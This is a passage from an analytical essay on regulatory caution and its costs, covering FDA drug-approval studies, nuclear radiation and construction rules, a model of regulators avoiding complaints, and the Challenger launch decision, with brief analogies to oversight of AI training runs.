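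Peltzman used ratings from three groups of experts to check whether the law mainly stopped drugs that did not work. He found that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. If that is right, most of the drugs the law kept off the market would have been of some use.

Grabowski and colleagues raised the more serious objection, that the model left out everything on the supply side. Chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, and the FDA pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany. Safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted them without the law to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies as well as Congress, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that this fear alone would have reduced the number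 of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing. Peltzman's method counts all of these as effects of the law, so his result is best read as an upper limit on the law's effect.

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, returned to the question with newer evidence, including the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Mulligan found that the fast approval had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines improved the outlook for the economy as well as people's health. Mulligan also argues that earlier calculations left out what people do while they wait. Many turn to treatments that the FDA does not regulate, some of them unsafe or useless, so refusing to approve a drug can itself cause harm.

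### What faster review bought

The US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provides a better test, because it made approval much faster within a few years. It allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from an initial $100,000 to $573,500 by 2004, and fees came to cover nearly half the cost of drug review.

In return, the FDA agreed to finish reviewing 90% of ordinary applications within twelve months (later ten) and 90% of applications for especially promising drugs within six. It could meet these deadlines without approving a drug, by sending the company a letter that listed what was wrong with the application.

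Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, measured how the Acts affected the time from application to approval, which fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times had already been falling by 1.7% a year, and at that rate would have reached 20.4 months by 2002. The Acts therefore account for 6.2 months of the 10-month drop, or roughly two-thirds, and most of their effect came in the first five years.

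This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law. If something else, such as pressure from patients, would have sped up reviews in the 1990s anyway, the law accounts for less of the speedup. The researchers adjusted for the type of drug and whether the FDA had given it priority, but they could not observe how quickly the FDA would have reviewed drugs in those years without user fees.

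Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, converted the time saved into money, and then into years of life. For each of 284 drugs, they estimated how much later the FDA would have approved it without the law. They shifted its entire sales history by that delay and calculated how much less the sales would have been worth in 1992, discounted at 3% a year. After subtracting fees and production costs, they found the companies had gained about $11 billion.

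The gain to patients is harder to measure, because many would have paid more for a drug than it cost them, and sales figures do not show how much more. Philipson and colleagues therefore estimated it under two alternative assumptions. If companies capture a drug's whole value until the patent runs out, patients gained about $7 billion. If patients also receive a share of the value while the patent lasts, and a larger share afterwards, they gained about $19 billion. Adding the companies' gain gives a total of between $18 billion and $31 billion. The researchers divided this total by $100,000, a common estimate of the value of a year of life, to get 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

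The life-years are a sum of money, some of which went to drug companies, converted at an assumed value per life-year. Nobody counted patients who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues also used a value of $300,000 per life-year, which reduces the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years.

To estimate the harm, they looked at nine drugs that companies submitted under the new law and that later left the market for safety reasons. The FDA's database of suspected side effects contained 3,252 deaths linked to these drugs. From the age and sex of the people who died, the researchers calculated a loss of about 56,000 life-years. Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks, accounted for almost 40% of that loss.

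They call this an extreme upper limit because they assumed that the drugs caused every one of those deaths, that the FDA would have refused all nine drugs without the law, and that none of the drugs helped anyone. Each assumption makes the law look worse than it probably was.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the published version of the study, has a slightly lower bottom end for the total gain, which it estimates at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The maximum loss is still about 56,000 life-years.

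The calculation leaves out several things, and they do not all point the same way:

- **Deaths that nobody reported.** A death enters the database only if someone suspects the drug. Philipson and Sun point out that many people who took Vioxx had other risk factors for heart attacks, which made it hard for juries to decide whether the drug was to blame. Doctors must have had the same difficulty, so many deaths probably went unreported.
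- **Illness.** The database also listed about 16,000 people who went to hospital and survived. The estimate ignores them.
- **Dangerous drugs that stayed on sale.** The researchers counted deaths only from drugs that left the market.
- **Similar drugs.** If patients already had a medicine that was nearly as good, getting the new one early was worth less than its sales suggest.
- **Patients who could not wait.** The method assumes that a late drug simply has its whole sales history later. If a better drug would have replaced it on the same date anyway, the lost months are gone for good, and the gain from speed is larger than the estimate.

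The result depends most on how many deaths went unreported. Discounted to 1992 in the same way as the gains, the loss of 56,000 life-years becomes about 44,000. The true loss would exceed the lowest 2008 estimate of the gain only if the database missed more than two-thirds of the deaths. But if a life-year is valued at $300,000, that lowest gain falls to about 47,000 life-years, and even a few missing deaths could make the loss larger than the gain. On most reasonable assumptions the law still did more good than harm, but the margin is much less certain than the figures of 310,000 and 56,000 suggest.

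In the same study, faster review increased the total value of the drugs by only about 1.2%, because most of their benefits would have arrived anyway, a few months later. The gain was still large in absolute terms because the drugs were worth so much. With the stakes used in the previous section, a check that was always right but reduced the benefit by 1.2% would be worth making even if the risk were only about 0.012%. AI models go out of date much faster than medicines, so holding a model for the same length of time would probably waste a larger share of its value.

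### One standard for every disease

A regulator can be too strict even if it works quickly. The FDA normally expects companies to design trials in which an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what this false-positive rate should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

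They gave each disease a severity between 0 and 1, based on how many people with it die or live with disability. They assumed that rejecting an effective drug harms each patient by the full severity of the disease, while approving a useless one harms each patient by 0.07, their estimate of the harm from side effects. They gave every drug a 50% chance of working. They also counted the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial, and to everyone who must wait until the trial ends for an effective one. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least harm on average. The table gives some of their results.

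| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

People with pancreatic cancer lose much more by missing an effective drug than by taking a useless one, so they should accept a much higher chance that an approved drug doesn't work. For diabetes and prostate cancer, the usual standard is too lenient. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges for the acceptable chance of approving a useless drug, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

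Whether the FDA is too cautious overall depends on whether one counts diseases or cases. The 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, but the five for which it is too lenient make up about three-quarters of all cases in the study. Those five are diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. If drugs for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best false-positive rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a lower chance would reduce it. The model also assumes that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, although many cancer drugs prolong life by only a few months. A smaller benefit should mean a stricter test. Later calculations for advanced cancers assumed only a modest extension of life but still gave best rates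 far above 2.5%.

If a board applied one blocking threshold to every training run, its policy would have the same flaw as a uniform 2.5% rule. It would be too strict for runs with exceptional expected benefits and too lenient for those with very small ones.

### Review speed and drug safety since the 1990s

The drug lag seems to have disappeared. A former FDA employee writes in Asterisk that the agency has in recent years reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator, including those in Europe. The author credits user fees, which helped the FDA more than double its staff between 2008 and 2019. Patient campaigns also pushed the agency to accept smaller trials for rare diseases and some cancers. This is an insider's account and gives no review times, but if it is roughly right, the gap Wardell found is no longer evidence that the FDA is slow.

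Philipson and colleagues found no statistically significant change in safety withdrawals as the FDA became faster, with between 2% and 3% of new drugs withdrawn both before and after 1992. They acknowledge that withdrawals are too rare for this to be a sensitive test, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase. Withdrawals are also a crude measure of harm, because most drugs that get a new warning stay on sale. Carpenter and other researchers have argued that the FDA makes more mistakes when it hurries to meet a deadline, which matters for how one should review a safety body's record.

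Vioxx did the most damage to the FDA's reputation. The agency approved the drug in 1999 and was slow to act as evidence of heart attacks and strokes built up, so Vioxx stayed on the market until 2004. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% by 2006.

The FDA is now changing the statistical standard itself. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with a prior, meaning what researchers already knew about the drug, for example from earlier trials or its effects on similar patients. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek explain in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the main change is for companies with substantial prior evidence. The FDA no longer holds them to a fixed limit for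 false positives, and they can propose another criterion for success, such as one that weighs risks against benefits. The old limit still applies if the prior contains little information.

This would allow different standards for different diseases, roughly as Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, although the guidance does not adopt their figures. The FDA expects the method to be especially useful for rare diseases and children's diseases, where there are few patients to study. It issued the guidance to keep a promise in its latest user-fee agreement with the industry.

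A company could choose an optimistic prior and so get a weak drug approved. Gelman and colleagues think that companies should state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result, and that everyone should agree on the criteria for success in advance. A safety case for an AI training run would raise the same problem, since a team could rely heavily on the safety of its earlier models.

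More flexible statistics alone will not make the FDA predictable. In February 2026 a senior official refused to consider Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with the high-dose vaccines that many older people receive. The FDA reversed the decision about a week later. The agency has also lost an estimated 15% of its staff to cuts, according to Asterisk, and others have resigned. If user fees sped up reviews by paying for more reviewers, losing reviewers could slow them again.

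### Did fear of blame cause the delay?

Philipson and Sun conclude that before 1992 the FDA was probably providing too much safety at the expense of speed. Even if they are right, fear of blame may not have been the cause, since applications also wait when reviewers have too many to read. The 1992 law paid for more reviewers, and approval times fell quickly with no clear rise in drug withdrawals, as one would expect if much of the problem had been a shortage of staff.

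The law also changed the incentives. Once there were deadlines, Congress and the drug companies could see when the FDA was late and blame it for the delay. The money and the deadlines arrived together, so the data on approval times cannot separate their effects.

American officials could also have been slower than their British counterparts because the law gave them more to check, even if they were no more afraid of criticism. Congress had ordered the FDA to demand proof that drugs worked. The British committee that reviewed new drugs in the 1960s concentrated on safety and left most questions about effectiveness to doctors, and companies submitted to its reviews voluntarily until 1971.

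The results for individual diseases fit the blame theory poorly. A regulator that feared scandal should be strictest with drugs for common, milder conditions, because a bad one would reach millions of people who were not desperate for treatment. But Montazerhodjat and Lo find the usual standard too lenient for those conditions. They trace the standard to quality testing in manufacturing, which suggests that regulators keep it largely out of habit.

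Some evidence does suggest that blame and praise influence drug reviewers. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, received a medal from President Kennedy in 1962. Her decision was clearly right because other countries had allowed the drug and seen the harm it did. An official who approves a good drug six months early gets no comparable recognition. Henry Miller's story about insulin, told in the previous section, describes the fear of blame from inside the agency.

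AIDS drugs provide a rough test of whether public pressure speeds approval, because AIDS patients organised and publicly blamed the FDA for delay. In the data that Philipson and colleagues used, approval took about 56% less time for AIDS drugs than for biologics (medicines made from living organisms), and about 26% less for cancer drugs, after allowing for priority status and other differences. Both groups of patients were seriously ill, so the severity of the disease is unlikely to explain the whole difference between AIDS and cancer drugs. But AIDS drugs were also new and closely related to one another, which may have made them easier to review.

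## Nuclear power: how much of the cost came from overregulation

Critics of nuclear regulation go further than critics of the FDA. They argue that officials who feared accidents made a useful technology too expensive to build, as well as delaying it. A nuclear regulator can usually stop a reactor without refusing it, by adding safety requirements until the power company gives up.

### Why the dose rules have no natural stopping point

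American radiation rules rest on two ideas. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small. Under the principle of "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), operators must keep doses below the legal limits and reduce them further as far as is reasonable.

*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that cancer is so common that researchers struggle to tell whether very low doses of radiation cause any of it. The legal limit for the public is 100 millirem a year on top of background radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that this dose would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. A flight across the United States gives a passenger about 3.5 millirem.

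LNT does not by itself require unlimited spending on reducing dose. Under the model, each unit of dose removed prevents the same small amount of cancer, but each further unit usually costs more to remove. The operator should stop when removing the next unit would cost more than the health benefit is worth. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the regulator has suggested $5,200 per person-rem (a dose of one rem, or 1,000 millirem, to one person) as an example of a reasonable price. If the 20.35% figure assumes 70 years of exposure, one rem carries a risk of about 1 in 2,000, so the suggested price values a prevented death at roughly $10 million. At that price, shielding that spared ten workers a tenth of a rem each would be worth $5,200.

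Without an agreed price, nobody can say when an operator has done enough. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, calls ALARA a "moving target" in McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). Once one plant achieves a lower dose, an inspector can treat that as proof that other plants could too. Loosening a requirement is also riskier for an official than adding one, because people would blame whoever loosened it for any later accident. Critics call this one-way movement a regulatory ratchet.

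The NRC now agrees that something like this happened. In July 2026 it proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the main dose limits. It wrote that operators had come to feel obliged to reduce doses by any available means, whether or not the reduction was worthwhile, and that the threat of penalties encouraged this. Many were willing to spend far more to avoid each person-rem than the NRC's own figure for what that was worth. Operators therefore faced one-sided blame, as officials did, because inspectors penalise a plant for too little protection but not for too much. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts similar over-testing by drug companies.

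Too much protection can even be dangerous. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who enters an area with airborne radioactive material. Full protective clothing and a respirator keep the dose low, but they also slow the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation.

The NRC changed its mind under political pressure. In 2021 it had rejected petitions to abandon LNT and ALARA, explaining that ALARA required operators to take only reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose. A 2025 executive order then directed the NRC to reconsider both. But the NRC kept LNT, which the order had criticized, because it could find no accepted alternative, so it did not simply defer to the order. Some outside experts share its new view of ALARA. Emily Caffrey, a health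 physicist, told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost". But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told McDermott that ALARA does allow trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it instead of scrapping it.

The NRC did not tighten the legal limit on workers' radiation doses. International experts lowered their recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC declined to follow them in its 1991 rules. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work towards a lower limit. Officials who cared only about avoiding blame would surely have adopted the stricter international figure, which would have been easy to defend.

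The dose rules also seem to account for little of a reactor's cost. The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry about $9.53 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. At the NRC's 7% discount rate, even a permanent saving of that size would be worth only about $136 million today, less than half a percent of that plant's cost. The NRC could not estimate every saving, and simpler rules might help designers of new reactors more than owners of old ones. But ALARA could account for much of the cost of nuclear power only if the NRC's estimate were far too low.

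### What a new rule costs a half-built plant

Rules that changed during construction probably added more to the cost. One of those changes followed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The cables for the backup safety systems ran close to those for the systems they backed up, so a single fire could disable both.

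The NRC was then two months old. Congress had separated it from the agency that promoted nuclear power. The NRC later required plants to keep the two sets of cables well apart or put fire barriers between them. If a plant was still being designed, its designers could move the cables on the drawings. If the cable room was already finished, workers had to add barriers or remove cables and reroute them through thick concrete walls, and inspectors had to check the result. Meanwhile, other workers might be idle, and the owner kept paying interest on the money already spent.

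The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes such rebuilding as the worst effect of the unstable rules of the 1970s and 1980s. It also cites Browns Ferry as a case where experience gave some justification for stricter rules, and says it is unknown whether the stricter rules as a whole were worth their cost. This concession carries some weight because Cato generally opposes regulation.

A requirement can be expensive without being excessive. The cable rule addressed a danger that nobody had properly understood until the fire. Much of its cost came from its timing, but the NRC could not have imposed it before it knew about the problem. (The NRC later had to justify new demands on existing plants, under a rule described in the section on giving reasons.) A safety body for AI would face the same difficulty if it discovered a new danger halfway through a training run. It could at least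 avoid adding tests for dangers it already knew about after it had approved a run.

### Construction costs in seven countries

If nuclear power is expensive by nature, costs should have risen steeply wherever companies built reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, which is 58% of all reactors ever built. Earlier studies had covered less than a third, according to the Breakthrough Institute's publication of the same title.

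Costs rose quickly in the United States but much more slowly in many of the other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus identifies the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as the turning point. Delays grew dramatically afterwards, and costs soared for plants already under construction, about a third of the American fleet.

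Two of the three researchers worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. Their critics also had a stake in the question, because they had written some of the earlier studies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that Lovering and colleagues had selected their data to suit their conclusion, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest by treating a plant as if it were built in one night.

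Overnight costs are useful for comparing labour and materials, but they leave out much of the cost of delay. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which the company spends at an even rate. The table shows the total cost, including interest, on the day the plant is finished.

| Construction time | 5% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 10 years | $6.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

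If construction time and the interest rate both double, the cost rises by $2.7 billion. The delay alone would have added about $0.8 billion and the higher rate about $0.7 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion arises only when both happen together, so nobody can assign it to either cause alone. American interest rates reached record levels in the early 1980s, while plants subject to the new rules after Three Mile Island were running late. A simple comparison of costs before and after the accident therefore overstates the effect of the rules, because it includes some of the effect of higher interest rates.

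The criticism does not settle whether costs rose everywhere. Including interest would make slow projects look more expensive in every country, but by different amounts. If the contrast between the United States and other countries holds up, it counts against the idea that reactors must become more expensive, but it does not show that American regulation caused the difference, because American companies, lenders and construction sites also differed from those abroad.

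### What made American plants more expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses five decades of data to break down the cost of American plants and find which parts became more expensive and why. Costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987.

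Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the containment building, which surrounds the reactor and is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They found that safety rules explained only part of the increase, although one would expect those rules to matter more here than almost anywhere else in the plant. Low labour productivity was a large problem. On recent plants, it was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

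They also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although costs normally fall as builders gain experience. A regulatory ratchet could explain this, because each plant would face more requirements than the one before. So could poor management, or differences between sites that forced builders to keep altering the design.

The costs of management failures and regulation overlap, so they can't be separated by counting supervision as one and thicker walls as the other. A company may hire more supervisors because the regulator demands more paperwork. Workers may look unproductive because they are waiting for an inspector or rebuilding something after a rule change. Safety rules were responsible for less than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 if they caused none of the costs outside the hardware, but their share could be well over half if they caused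 many of those costs too. The study makes it hard to believe that safety rules explain the whole rise, but it can't determine their exact share.

Weak demand was another cause. American demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and power companies began to cancel reactors several years before Three Mile Island. They also slowed some projects because they no longer needed the power so soon. Counting all the delay of those years as regulatory delay therefore exaggerates the NRC's effect.

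### What happened when Japan and Germany closed reactors

Studies of closed reactors show the forgone benefits more clearly, because the plants already existed and researchers could see what replaced them. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan stopped its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that electricity became more expensive, people used less energy, and more people died during very cold weather.

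An earlier version of the study, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that expensive electricity had killed more people than the accident. The summary of the published version does not repeat this claim. It should be treated with caution, because it depends on whether one blames the accident for deaths during the evacuation. More importantly, keeping the reactors closed could only prevent future accidents, so the closure should be judged against the accidents they might have had if they had kept running. On the other side, counting only deaths in cold weather leaves out other deaths caused by the closure, those from breathing the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

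Germany closed almost half of its reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) used data on individual power plants to estimate how each would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on an economics blog, quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. These figures imply a value of more than $7.6 million per life, and a lower value would reduce the total cost considerably.

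The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022, under the same title) gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the likelihood or cost of a nuclear accident.

A rough calculation suggests that closing Germany's reactors cost more than the reduction in accident risk was worth. Suppose that another accident like Fukushima would cost €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of its own costs. Avoiding that risk would justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the closures removed an annual risk of 1.5% to 4%. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years and had two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors together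 had an annual risk of about 0.2%. They would have had to be at least six times as dangerous as the average reactor to justify the closures.

However, neither shutdown provides much evidence about how a regulator behaves. In Germany, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and parliament made the decision, after years of argument about nuclear power. The abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes attributes it to "German authorities", which readers could easily take to mean safety officials. The government's panel of reactor experts had found no urgent technical reason to close the plants.

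Japan's case is more mixed. At first, national and local politicians kept reactors closed after their routine inspections. From 2013, reactors also had to meet a new regulator's standards before they could restart. That regulator was created because the old one had failed so badly. Some of the later delay may be due to the new regulator's caution, but local politicians and courts also held up restarts.

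The two countries do show that an accident can lead governments to overrule whatever threshold a safety body has chosen. The member states of a joint AI laboratory could likewise shut it down after an accident, even if its safety body thought most of the work should continue.

### What accidents add to the bill

These reactions also strengthen the case for strict rules. For a nuclear accident, the loss L in the threshold formula should include both the damage around the plant and the benefits lost when frightened governments close safe reactors elsewhere. If Fukushima caused Germany's closures, ten years of them add €30 billion to €80 billion to the cost of the accident. Even someone who cared only about cheap, clean electricity would have wanted a much stricter regulator at Fukushima.

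The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, and studies have found no clear effect on public health, but it was followed by years of delay and rising costs at other plants. A stricter rule that prevented the accident might have made American reactors cheaper overall. Counting only the deaths that safety rules prevent therefore understates their benefits.

The argument has limits. An industry could use the fear of public overreaction to defend any rule, even one that prevents no accidents and so does nothing to protect the industry. The additional loss also depends on how people react, so better public information might reduce it more cheaply than another safety system would. Jarvis and colleagues recommend telling policymakers and the public more about the health effects of air pollution.

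### Faster licensing since 2025

American licensing has recently become much faster. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reproduces the NRC's announcement that its review of a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, which began in July 2025, took 14 months, four fewer than planned. In November 2026 the NRC approved a plant with four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. It was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

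The NRC has also changed its rules quickly. It finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The 2024 ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order had both pressed it to be more efficient.

These reviews suggest that some of the earlier slowness was avoidable. The NRC could hardly have speeded up so much in such a short time if every step of a long review had been essential. But the comparison makes the new system look a little better than it is, because the Clinch River site had held an early site permit since 2019 and the NRC had already done some of the work. Both projects also need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel, and a construction permit doesn't show whether the companies can build the plants at a reasonable price.

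Some of the time saved may also come from checking less. In November 2026 the NRC announced that it would limit reviews by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to novel designs and other issues important to safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the change should help the agency meet the deadlines in the executive order. The committee's chairman supported the change. Focusing the experts on the hardest problems may be sensible, but nobody will know whether they missed anything until the new reactors have run for years.

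The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said of the Clinch River decision, "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like." An official who feared blame only for accidents would have little reason to boast about speed. The president and Congress have given the agency's leaders a reason to avoid delay, much as deadlines did at the FDA. Enough political pressure can therefore reverse the tendency to blame safety regulators only for accidents.

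### How much of the cost came from fear of blame

How much fear of blame added to the cost of American reactors depends on three shares: the share of the rise in costs caused by safety rules, the share of that spending beyond what an impartial regulator would have required, and the share of that excess caused by fear of blame. If each share were half, fear of blame would account for one-eighth of the rise. Nobody has measured the second or third share, and Eash-Gates and colleagues could not fully separate the first from the effects of bad management.

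Comparing countries gives another reason to doubt that blame was the main cause. Nuclear officials in France, Japan and South Korea also had more to fear from an accident than from a plant that nobody built. If that were enough to make costs soar, costs should have soared in all three countries, but Lovering and colleagues found much milder increases in many places outside the United States. American officials may have faced harsher blame, perhaps because opponents could take them to court more easily, but then the legal system matters as much as the blame.

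One-sided blame probably encouraged excessive spending to reduce small radiation doses and made existing rules harder to remove. That spending seems to have been low compared with the price of a plant, and the effect on removing rules is hard to measure. The larger costs came from changing half-built plants, borrowing at high rates and managing workers badly. Fear of blame may have contributed to the changes during construction, but so did real discoveries such as the one at Browns Ferry.

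## When safety bodies permit too much

Fear of blame can also make a regulator too lenient. Klein and Tabarrok's argument about the FDA assumes that people hear about the victims of a lenient decision but never about the victims of a strict one. In some industries the reverse is true, because a company knows at once when a regulator has been too strict with it and has every reason to tell the press, while the public may never learn that a decision was too lenient.

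### A model of officials who avoid complaints

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who sets prices for an electricity company. The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator should cut the price if costs are low and leave it alone if they are high.

The regulator has some evidence about the costs. An able regulator reads it correctly more often than a less able one. Regulators know their own ability, but outsiders don't. Regulators take satisfaction in deciding correctly, and they also want future employers and professional peers to think them able. The game has four steps:

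1. The company lets it be known that it will publicise any unjustified price cut and keep quiet about lenient mistakes.
2. The regulator looks at the evidence and decides.
3. The company complains or stays silent, as it said it would.
4. Outsiders revise their opinion of the regulator.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half read it correctly 60% of the time. If they all act on their reading, outsiders will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a justified price cut and 20% after an unjustified one. If the regulator leaves the price alone, nobody learns whether that was right, so the estimate stays at 50%.

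A less able regulator whose evidence points to low costs expects a reputation of 44% from cutting the price (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%) and 50% from doing nothing. An able regulator in the same position expects 56% from the cut and makes it. Less able regulators who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes leave a price too high, although they believe they should cut it.

They can't do this every time. If less able regulators never cut prices, any price cut would prove that a regulator was able, so the less able ones would all want to make one. The bias in this example is moderate. Even a less able regulator who cared about almost nothing except reputation would skip only about 13% of the cuts that the evidence supported.

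In the model, the direction of the error depends on which mistakes somebody is able and willing to expose. If a well-informed group exposed only lenient mistakes, less able regulators would instead become too tough, which is close to what Klein and Tabarrok say about the FDA. If both kinds of mistake were exposed, the bias would disappear. In the example, doing nothing would then give the less able regulator an expected reputation of 36%, compared with 44% for cutting the price.

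### The test on electricity prices

Each American state has a commission that regulates the prices of private utilities. When a utility's costs rise, the company can ask for a formal review to raise its prices. When costs fall, only the commission has much reason to start a review, so a commission that does nothing is being lenient. Leaver followed 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990.

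Nobody can directly observe how much commissioners care about their reputation, so Leaver used the length of their terms as a proxy, reasoning that a commissioner with a short term has to think about the next job sooner. The theory then predicts more reviews under longer terms, especially when costs are falling. The main rival theory is capture, in which companies buy favourable decisions. It predicts fewer reviews under longer terms, because a corrupt relationship takes time to build.

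The data were evidence against capture. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. An extra year in the term was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The published *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) reports the same pattern of more reviews and lower bills.

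The 2007 version puts the saving at about $20 per household a year, which looks too high. That figure is based on a household using about 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times the American average in the 1980s. With average use, the saving would be closer to $6.

The test has other weaknesses. The records did not consistently show who had started each review, so Leaver counted them all, including those that companies wanted. The lower prices suggest that the reviews companies wanted did not drive the result. Commissioners with longer terms also have more experience, which might make them readier to open a review. However, when states shortened terms, the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points before the commissioners could have lost any experience. Leaver still leaves open whether experience explains the result. The extra effect of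 falling costs was not statistically significant when she compared each company only with itself over time.

### NASA's safety staff

Unlike a utility commission, which is separate from the companies it regulates, NASA's safety offices were part of the organisation they checked. The safety body of a joint AI laboratory would also be part of the organisation it checks.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The night before, engineers and executives at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended a delay. *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, from The Public's Radio, describes how NASA officials pushed back. The launch had already slipped five times, and the engineers could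 not prove that the seals would fail. Brian Russell, then a programme manager at Thiokol, says nobody could have met that standard, because the engineers could show only a significant increase in risk. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later in 1986, found that nobody had invited a safety representative to that discussion and that the team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one. It also found that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

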